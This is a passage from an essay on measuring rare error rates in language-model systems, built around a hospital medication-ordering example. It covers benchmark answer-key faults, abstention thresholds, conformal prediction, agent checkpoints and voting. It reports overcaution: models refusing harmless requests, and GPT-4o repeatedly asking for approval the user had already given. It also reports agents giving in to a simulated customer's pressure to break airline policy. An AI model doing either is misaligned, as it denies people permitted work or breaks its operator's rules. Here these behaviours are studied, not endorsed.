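The model will change too. Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every fix, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. The same applies to a new version of a language model, or even a reworded prompt. If the hospital switches models twice a year, it will process about 182,500 orders between switches. Processing them all without an error would only show that the error rate is below about 1 in 61,000, and the count would then restart at zero. A hospital can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines and freezing it. If it rents a model instead, it depends on how long the vendor keeps the old version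 available.

### Errors in the answer key

Testers also have to recognise every failure, and the answer keys they rely on are often wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline set because they were faulty. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did their own audit of the same 50 tasks and found 25 faulty. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel a booking when the airline's written policy forbade it. In other tasks, a bug made the grader reject correct cancellations.

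These faults lowered the scores substantially. The average pass^5 of 13 models was 20.8% on the full set but 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks.

Label errors like these set a floor on the error rates that a test can measure. If the answer key is wrong for 1 order in 100, a perfect model will appear to make errors 1% of the time, and its score will not distinguish it from a model that really makes some errors. An audit helps, but auditors disagree. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 of the airline tasks and an earlier audit by Amazon flagged 24, but only 20 tasks were flagged by both. When Kirgis and colleagues asked two language models to audit the tasks, the models flagged 35 and 33, including many that the human auditors considered sound.

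Recent tests have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) found that the reference solutions to 22 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, failed the tasks' own checks in the researchers' set-up. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) had to correct 101 of its 580 tasks before including them.

Testers can measure lower error rates if they recheck every apparent failure, because some failures are mistakes in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this for questions from 15 older tests to create what they call "platinum benchmarks". They gave each question to several models and inspected it by hand if any model got it wrong. In SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the answer key gave 2 as the number of bags of cookies someone had, although the question stated that there were 14. After the clean-up, the average number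 of errors per model on SVAMP fell from 18.8 to 4.3.

The remaining errors were real, and some followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, sometimes rounded up a number that was already whole. It correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then answered 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Such errors are easy to dismiss as noise when bad questions cause most of a test's apparent errors.

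Rechecking apparent failures can't reveal cases where the model's output and the answer key contain the same mistake. These missed errors are the more serious problem for the hospital because they make the system look safer than it is, while a false alarm only takes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time. If the checkers miss half of the dangerous errors, the hospital can only conclude from n apparently clean orders that the error rate is below 6/n, and it needs 22 million of them instead of 11 million.

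### Estimating failures too rare to count

Several research groups have tried to estimate the rates of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make a failure common, measure how often it occurs, and use that measurement to calculate its normal rate.

Their main example is a small open model, Qwen3-8B, writing programs that compare two secret codes. An ordinary comparison can leak information through the time it takes, so the researchers trained the model further to write a safer kind. Unsafe programs then became so rare that 2,000 attempts usually contained none. As they put it, "zero is not a rate", and the clean result didn't even show whether the extra training had helped.

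ALE compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the extra training to find the direction in which the training moved the model. It then pushes the model the opposite way, beyond its original state, until failures are common. In one batch of 1,024 attempts, 124 failed, or about 12%. On a logarithmic scale, the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as the push gets weaker, and ALE calculates the slope from the token probabilities of those 124 failures.

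In that example, the trained model was 5.5 steps away from the point where ALE measured the failures. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each step, the estimate would be 12% divided by 5^5.5, or about 1 in 58,000. If it fell sixfold, the estimate would be about 1 in 159,000. A modest error in the slope therefore changes the estimate a lot.

In the researchers' tests, 37 of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. ALE could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled attempts, whereas direct counting can require hundreds of thousands. In its worst underestimate, ALE put the rate at about an eighth of the measured value. The tests covered one small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also needs the full token probabilities from before and after the training, which a hospital renting a commercial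 model would not normally have.

Other methods also concentrate sampling where failures are likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a model steered towards harmful outputs, and corrects for the steering by weighting each output according to how likely the normal model was to write it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more samples to unfinished outputs that seem to be leading to a failure.

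Failures can also be rare because the inputs that cause them are rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The highest probability grew in a regular way as they added queries, so they extrapolated from the ten highest. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries.

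These methods can help a developer compare two models or identify one that is clearly too risky. They are too imprecise to certify the hospital's system, whose limit is about 36 times lower than the lowest rates estimated with ALE.

### What the hospital can do instead

The hospital can start with shadow running, in which the model drafts an order for every real note but nobody acts on the draft, so patients aren't put at risk. Clinicians write the orders as usual, and staff compare them with the model's drafts. Three months would produce about 90,000 drafts, and if none were dangerous, the rate of dangerous drafts would probably be below about 1 in 30,000. Staff could save time by checking only the drafts that differ from the clinician's order, but they would miss any mistake the clinician and the model both made. Shadow running also can't show how carefully pharmacists will check the model's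 orders once those orders count.

The next step is a staged release. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before moving from a pilot to full use. They also recommend repeating the tests over time, because the databases and tools around an agent change. The hospital could begin on one ward, with drugs that are hard to overdose on and a pharmacist checking every order.

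The rule of three shows why the stages should grow gradually. After n clean orders, the 95% bound still allows about three dangerous ones in the next n. If the hospital went straight from 1,000 clean orders to a year's 365,000, the bound would allow about 1,100 dangerous orders in that year.

Testers should also search for failures where they expect them, such as in orders involving drugs with similar names, weights in pounds or doses for children. This finds errors faster than testing on random notes, but to estimate the failure rate in use, the hospital has to weight the failure rate for each kind of case by how common that kind is. If 2% of orders are for children and the model gets 1 in 500 of those dangerously wrong, children's orders alone add 1 dangerous error per 25,000 orders to the overall rate.

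A targeted search can also reveal differences between models with similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of tasks in which a simulated customer pressured the agent to break the airline's rules. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same pass^5 score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

A safety case uses this evidence to support each claim in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The hospital could argue that the model gets at most 1 order in 1,000 dangerously wrong, and that the safeguards let through at most 1 in 3,650 of those orders. Multiplying these two rates gives the limit of 1 in 3.65 million.

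Splitting the target cuts the number of tests from 11 million to about 14,000. By the rule of three, the first claim needs 3,000 clean orders. For the second, testers could plant about 11,000 dangerous orders and see whether the safeguards catch every one. Each result has up to a 5% chance of being misleading, so the hospital could be at least 90% confident in the two claims together.

The test's weak point is that the planted errors must be as hard to catch as the model's own. Errors testers invent may be more obvious, and pharmacists may be more alert if they know a test is under way. Shadow running would supply some genuine errors to plant, but at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 it would produce only about 90 in three months.

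A safety case has to defend such assumptions openly. Ladkin and Littlewood say that a statistical safety case should include evidence that the tests match the intended use and that testers detect every failure. Ashmore warns against filling a gap with a convenient number. Engineers sometimes assign software an absurdly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹, when calculating a whole system's risk. This leads them to improve other components, even if the software is the weakest part. The hospital would make the same mistake if it assumed without testing that its pharmacists catch every dangerous order.

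## When should a system decline to answer?

The hospital's safety case allows the model to get 1 order in 1,000 dangerously wrong, as long as the safeguards stop nearly all of those errors. Abstention is probably the simplest safeguard, because the software only has to return an order to the clinician who wrote the note. Abstaining makes the remaining orders safer only if the software can identify the orders it is likely to get wrong.

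### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses λ points. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, which beats abstaining when p is above λ/(1 + λ). The system should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds this threshold, t, which corresponds to a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t).

The threshold is 50% if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, 90% if it does 9 times as much, and 99.99% if it does 9,999 times as much. In the hospital, a correct order might save a clinician a minute, and 9,999 minutes is about a month of full-time work. Most people would consider a fatal overdose far worse than a lost month of work, so even 99.99% is probably too low for orders that could kill a patient.

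The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* covers machines that classify patterns such as printed characters. Chow's "reject option" lets the machine refuse a pattern when even the most probable label isn't probable enough. The cut-off depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

Kalai and colleagues want to build the same rule into the tests that developers use to compare language models. Most tests don't penalize errors, so the threshold is zero and any guess is worthwhile. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

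"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to each question that states a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams already deduct marks for wrong answers. If the target is part of the question, a single model can do best at every target by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above t. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions with different targets and comparing the error rates.

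Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match a general test's penalties to real harms, because the harms differ between applications. But a hospital buying software for one purpose can choose a penalty for its own orders.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold for answering lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk.

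Suppose the hospital's 1,000 daily orders include 900 routine ones, 90 uncommon ones, and 10 strange ones. The software makes a dangerous error on 1 in 18,000 routine orders, 1 in 200 uncommon ones, and 1 in 20 strange ones. This averages one dangerous error a day, as before. The last column of the table scores each policy with a penalty of 9,999, counting every order without a dangerous error as correct.

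| Orders the software answers | Coverage | Selective risk | Dangerous errors in ten years | Points per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,650 | −9,000 |
| Routine and uncommon | 99% | 1 in 1,980 | 1,825 | −4,010 |
| Routine only | 90% | 1 in 18,000 | 183 | +400 |
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Handing back the 10 strange orders halves the errors, with 20 orders handed back for each error avoided. For the uncommon orders, the figure is 200. With this penalty both are worthwhile, and using the software without abstention is much worse than not using it at all. Even the best policy leaves about 183 dangerous errors in ten years, and the other safeguards would have to stop all but one of them.

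Handing back orders lowers selective risk only if the software picks the ones it is more likely to get wrong. If it handed back 100 orders at random, selective risk would stay at 1 in 1,000.

### Where confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one, or to ask it whether its answer is right. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an older experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange toy blocks and then judged its own plans. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only 1 of the 55 valid ones. Using only the accepted plans would have reduced the error rate from 45% to 41%. Newer models may judge their own answers more accurately, but the hospital would have to measure that.

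A second sign of uncertainty is disagreement among the answers when the software runs the same request several times. Simple text comparison doesn't work, because "5 mg" and "0.005 g" look different but mean the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to help group the answers by meaning, then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

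If ten answers all mean 5 mg, the semantic entropy is 0. If nine mean 5 mg and one means 50 mg, it is about 0.47. If the answers split evenly among five doses, it is about 2.3. The software abstains when the entropy is above a chosen limit. This method can detect arbitrary guesses, but a model that misreads an abbreviation the same way every time has an entropy of 0. Ten samples are also too few for a threshold of 99.99%. Even if the model gave a different answer in about one run in four, all ten answers would still agree about 5% of the time.

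Developers can also train a model to produce a confidence figure. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q. It earns 1 point for a correct answer, and loses (1 − q)² if the answer is right or q² if it is wrong. The average loss is smallest when q equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, for example, the model loses an average of 0.21 points by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%.

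This reward barely distinguishes between very high confidence levels. Stating q when the true chance is p lowers the score by an extra (q − p)² points on average. A model that states 99.99% when the true chance is 99.9% makes ten times as many errors as its stated confidence implies, but loses less than a millionth of a point on average. However the confidence figure is produced, the hospital would need about 30,000 orders without an error to confirm that 99.99% is accurate, by the rule of three.

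### Calibrated on average

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score may not separate right answers from wrong ones. If the hospital's software reported 99.9% for every order, any threshold would either accept all the orders or reject them all.

An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose the software reports 99% confidence for a batch of orders, of which 90% are for adults and 10% for children. If it gets 0.1% of the adults' orders and 9.1% of the children's orders wrong, the overall error rate is 1%, as reported. But the actual rate is a tenth of that for adults and about nine times that for children. The hospital can find such a group by checking calibration separately for children, for each ward and for each class of drug, but each check needs its own test orders.

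### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan their actions.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot's language model lists a few possible actions and gives each a probability. Before the system can decide whether to act or ask, engineers have to calibrate it for a tolerated failure rate, such as 10%.

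1. They collect 99 tasks for which they know the right action.
2. For each task, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. On a new task, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. It acts if exactly one is left, and otherwise asks a person.

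If the plastic bowl gets 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and that option got 93%, the robot would go ahead.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new task comes from the same source as the 99 calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and in those cases the right action stays in the set. The guarantee holds however poor the language model is, but a poor model will produce large sets and often ask for help.

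This 90% applies to all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help. If the robot acts alone on only 20% of tasks, the permitted failures, 10% of all tasks, could all be among those. Half of its unassisted actions would then be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold. Anyone concerned with selective risk has to measure it separately.

Very low failure rates also require a lot of calibration data. For a failure-rate limit of ε, the engineers need at least 1/ε − 1 calibration tasks, which is 9,999 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. With fewer, the method keeps every option. With exactly 9,999, the worst score sets the cut-off, so one wrong entry in the answer key could make the system ask about everything. The hospital's limit of 1 in 3.65 million would take nearly 3.65 million orders with known answers. That is fewer than the 11 million clean orders from the rule of three, because the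 conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected, so the failure rate with the set it has may exceed the limit.

### Removing doubtful claims from a text

A written answer, unlike a robot's choice from a short list, can contain many claims, some right and some wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) extends the conformal method to such answers. The paper's system splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cut-off.

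For each calibration answer, the engineers find the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains, raising the cut-off can only remove claims, so those that remain are still true at every higher cut-off. The engineers can therefore rank these cut-offs as KnowNo's engineers rank scores, and choose one high enough for, say, 90% of the answers. A new answer from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim after the deletions.

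An empty answer contains no false claims, so the method can always meet its target by deleting everything. Mohri and Hashimoto report keeping most of the original text with correctness guarantees of 80% to 90%. Stricter targets require more deletions. A shorter but more reliable text may be better for a leaflet about a drug's side effects, unless the method deletes an important warning. Deleting a doubtful dose from a medication order makes the order unusable, so the software might as well abstain. Similarly, a true conclusion may be of little use without the reasoning steps that support it.

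Both uses of conformal prediction have the same two limits. The guarantee is an average over cases, so if 2% of orders are for children, a 99% guarantee would allow the system to fail on half of them. Like the rule of three, the guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the earlier ones, so a change in the hospital's notes could break it without warning from the software.

### How often models guess

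Several tests measure how well current models abstain without added mechanisms. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on.

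*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often answer the unsolvable ones anyway. This would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument about rewards for guessing. It also suggests that better training could help, since the model wouldn't need new knowledge to abstain.

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software engineering. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. At a rate of 50%, half of those responses were wrong, and the rest were abstentions or partly correct answers.

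| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the figure for Opus comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The two Gemini figures also appear in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the results page for the current version. Calling all of these wrong answers guesses is a simplification, because some are probably mistakes made with high confidence.

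A model can have a low rate without knowing more than other models. The results page also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus. If partly correct answers are rare, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and got 7% of those wrong, while Opus answered about 83% and got 21% wrong. Opus answered more questions correctly, about 65% of the full set compared with Carbon's 59%.

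The net score subtracts 1 point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. If the penalty were 9 points, Carbon would score about 18 and Opus about −91. With the hospital's penalty of 9,999, both would score far below a model that never answers. A buyer should therefore recalculate any published ranking with a penalty suited to the task.

These rates have changed quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Google's leading model in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Both results come from the older version of the test, so they are not strictly comparable with the table. The large differences between today's leading models still suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them.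 The hospital can supply most facts in the prompt, so AbstentionBench's questions with missing information are closer to its real danger than recall of obscure facts.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

An agent that guesses may delete a record or make an unauthorised payment. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents should pause for specific reasons tied to the next action, not because of general uncertainty. They call this informed abstention and give three reasons to pause: a required detail is missing, the agent cannot confirm the current state of the system, or the user has not approved a step with serious consequences.

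An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" should ask which Sarah, how much and why. If an agent can't confirm that an earlier step worked, it should make one limited check and then either continue or hand the task to a person. Before a serious commitment, it should describe exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval.

A study in June 2026 tested seven models from four developers on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of the tasks, the right response was to stop. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything needed, including approval. The models tried the tasks in three set-ups: one with no abstention policy, one with a policy in the prompt, and one with a checkpoint, a separate program that intercepted every action before it took effect.

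The checkpoint looked for missing fields, then checked the system's state up to five times, half a second apart. Finally, a second language model read the conversation and judged whether the user had approved the action. This second model could not see the agent's reasoning, so an argument that misled the agent would not necessarily mislead it.

In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of hazardous tasks stopped and the second is the percentage of safe tasks completed.

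| Model | No policy | Prompt only | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 / 25 | 76 / 4 | 91 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 / 54 | 78 / 67 | 88 / 83 |

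The prompt made every model stop hazardous tasks more often, but its effect on safe tasks differed between models. GPT-4o went from completing 19 of the 24 safe tasks to 1, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini completed more safe tasks than before. A hospital that writes "be careful" into a prompt therefore can't predict the effect without testing it.

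The checkpoint stopped more hazardous tasks than the prompt did for every model, and its results varied much less between models. It missed about a tenth of the hazardous tasks, but some of those misses may have been harmless. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think the agent sometimes declined on its own, so the checkpoint had nothing to block. The checkpoint also reduced the number of safe tasks Llama completed from 22 to 18.

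With 24 safe tasks, each one changes a model's score by about 4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The models are also well behind today's best, and a language model generated the tasks from 24 examples written by people. The experiment is better evidence for putting the decision to stop outside the agent than for any particular success rate. In the hospital, a similar checkpoint could block an order with no dose, but it would let through an order with the wrong dose filled in.

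### Training models to fail gracefully

Developers can also reward abstention during training. In October 2026, Arora and colleagues gave models 1 point for success, c points for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", and 0 for an error. Answering scores higher on average than the fallback only if the model's chance of success is above c, which is the threshold rule with c in place of t.

In practice, models trained with standard methods often failed to learn the rule. A model early in training solves few problems, so it can get a higher reward by abstaining on every problem. Once it almost always abstains, it has almost no successes to learn from, and training stalls. In a maze task, models trained with two standard methods were abstaining 100% of the time within a few training steps.

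Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises (1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error). The first logarithm falls without limit as successes become rare, so the objective never favours abstaining every time, which is a drawback for error-intolerant tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and c is 0.8. The simple reward would have it always abstain, but the new objective is highest when it attempts the problem in about 22% of runs.

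Arora and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its error rate fell from 79.1% with the boldest instruction to 8.9% with the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't make the model's answers reliable. The bold version solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one solved at most 17.8%. The cautious version therefore answered at most 26.7% of them, and at least a third of its answers were wrong. The headline error rate is low mainly because the model abstained so often.

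The training partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's abstention score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 as the instructions became more cautious. This score combines how many unanswerable questions the model declined to answer with how many of its abstentions were justified. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model scored 0.59.

Caution can sometimes increase success. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a model trained with c = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. The second model's errors became more frequent late in the game, when it had nothing to gain from playing safe. Arora and colleagues suggest that the cautious model steered towards safer positions from which it could still win. They have not yet tested the method on coding agents or long tasks.

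### The cost of abstaining too often

The simple scoring rule gives 0 points for abstention, but handing a case back usually has drawbacks. A clinician has to write the order, the patient may have to wait, and the clinician can also make a mistake. Suppose clinicians get 2 orders in 10,000 dangerously wrong when they write them by hand. With a penalty of 9,999, each abstention then scores about −2 points on average, and the software should answer whenever its own error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Two of those three errors match the clinicians' rate, and the third is extra risk accepted in exchange for the work saved. A threshold of 99.99% would be too strict because it would send some orders to clinicians who are more likely than the software to get them wrong.

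Delay can be dangerous in an emergency, so the right confidence threshold for answering may be lower for an urgent order than for a repeat prescription. The hospital could also let clinicians write urgent orders directly, without waiting for the software to decide.

Models can also abstain when they should answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian mention two tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, for whether models refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. A hospital model that does this might decline every opioid order, including routine ones for patients recovering from surgery. Clinicians might then learn to reword their notes until the software accepts them, which would defeat the purpose of abstention.

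An abstention is more useful when it specifies what is missing. A clinician who reads "The note gives no weight for this child" can fix the problem in a few seconds, but one who reads "I can't complete this order" has to start again. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend recording each pause with its reason and outcome. The hospital could use these records to find, for example, a note template that often omits the weight. Correcting the template would increase coverage without raising the risk.

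The hospital also needs enough staff to handle the orders the software returns. If it returns 100 orders a day and each takes a minute, the hospital's clinicians will together spend less than two hours a day on them. But a new drug or a faulty template could raise the number to several hundred overnight. If the hospital has cut its staff by then, managers will be tempted to lower the threshold just when the software is receiving unfamiliar cases.

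## Can repeated runs and voting remove the errors?

Abstention takes clinicians' time because it sends difficult orders back to them. The hospital could also run the model several times on each order and take the most common answer, which uses computing power instead. Voting removes almost all errors that vary from run to run, but if the model makes the same error in most runs, voting can make that error almost certain to be the final answer.

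### A million moves without a mistake

In the puzzle Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The leading models of 2025 could rarely write out a full solution for more than about six disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

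MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves and makes a separate call to the model for each one. The prompt gives the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the model doesn't have to process a long history of earlier moves. It replies with the next move and the new position. Splitting also makes voting affordable, because two votes count as the same only if they match exactly, and long outputs rarely do. A model that gets 99% of moves right would, by the paper's cost formula, cost more than 10,000 times as much to run if each call produced 1,000 moves instead of one.

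For each move, MAKER keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones than the swapped sequence, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. If p is 0.99, the odds that the leading answer is right are 99 to 1 after a single vote and 99^k to 1 with a lead of k.

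| Required lead, k | Odds of deciding one move correctly | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 99 to 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% |
| 4 | 96 million to 1 | 99% |

Each extra vote by which the winning answer must lead makes an error about 99 times rarer and adds only about one call per move, so voting can still control errors in very long tasks.

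MAKER also throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and samples again. In long responses, the model's reasoning had usually become confused and repetitive. Roughly 1 in 10 responses over about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 1 in 1,000 shorter ones.

The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model now well behind the best, and required a lead of three votes. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

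In theory, the same method would solve the hospital's problem. If the model gets 1 order in 1,000 dangerously wrong and its errors are independent, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the rate to about 1 in a billion, well below the hospital's limit of 1 in 3.65 million. This would take only about three runs per order.

### What the result depends on

The prompt included the method for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to follow instructions. Each step had exactly one correct move, which made votes easy to compare. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle as a clean test of carrying out many steps, and they acknowledge that ordinary code can solve it.

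The most demanding condition is that the right answer must be the most likely one at every step. In an early check, two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves never got the same move wrong. In the full run, however, the first two votes were sometimes both wrong on the same move. If errors were independent, this would have happened on one or two moves in the whole puzzle. It happened much more often when Meyerson and colleagues kept overlong responses and repaired misformatted ones, and less often when they discarded both.

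One move, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong responses the model read one list from the wrong end. It took the top disk to be number 14 when it was number 2, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. At least eight of the votes must have been wrong for a lead of three to appear only on the 18th. Independent errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would practically never produce that, even in a million moves.

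The right answer won the vote, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew extra samples. This was partly luck, because the wrong responses made the same move but wrote down the new position in two different ways, which split their vote. If the misreading had been somewhat more common on this move, the whole run would probably have failed.

Later work has mostly stayed with exact calculations. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version on multiplication, in which the model voted on how to split the problem as well as on the answers. It solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used votes of three to compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent calls. In a typical error, the model worked out a sum correctly and then subtracted the wrong multiple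 of 2³².

Results were less encouraging on a task closer to practical work. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined models that plan which software tools to use, and in what order, for jobs such as assessing damage after a disaster. It found 265 cases in which a correct plan was among the samples but lost the vote. Some of the winning plans used the wrong tool. A few were as good as the correct plan but listed independent steps in a different order, so an exact comparison rejected them. This second problem affects treatment plans written in free text but not medication orders with fixed fields.

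### When more votes make an error certain

Suppose 999 of the hospital's 1,000 daily orders are ordinary, and the model gets each of them dangerously wrong in 1 run out of 2,500. The remaining order contains an abbreviation that the model misreads in 60% of runs. With one run per order, the model still gets about 1 order in 1,000 wrong.

| Required lead, k | Error rate, ordinary orders | Error rate, orders with the abbreviation | Error rate, all orders |
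|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 2,500 | 60% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 6.2 million | 69% | 1 in 1,440 |
| 3 | 1 in 16 billion | 77% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 10 | practically zero | 98% | 1 in 1,020 |

Voting almost eliminates the errors on ordinary orders, but the abbreviation then causes nearly all the remaining errors. Raising the required lead beyond two votes makes the overall result worse. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general rule that, as votes from repeated samples of one model increase, accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the right answer is the most common one. To meet its limit by voting alone, the hospital would need fewer than 1 in 3.65 million orders to be the kind the model misreads.

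The hospital can catch more errors with the same runs by accepting an answer only when all three runs agree. The misread order then gets through with the wrong dose only 21.6% of the time (0.6³). The overall error rate falls to about 1 in 4,600, and the system sends about two orders a day back to clinicians. But if the model misreads the abbreviation in 95% of runs, all three runs will agree on the wrong dose 86% of the time.

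Engineers have used disagreement this way for decades. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

### Programs written by different people

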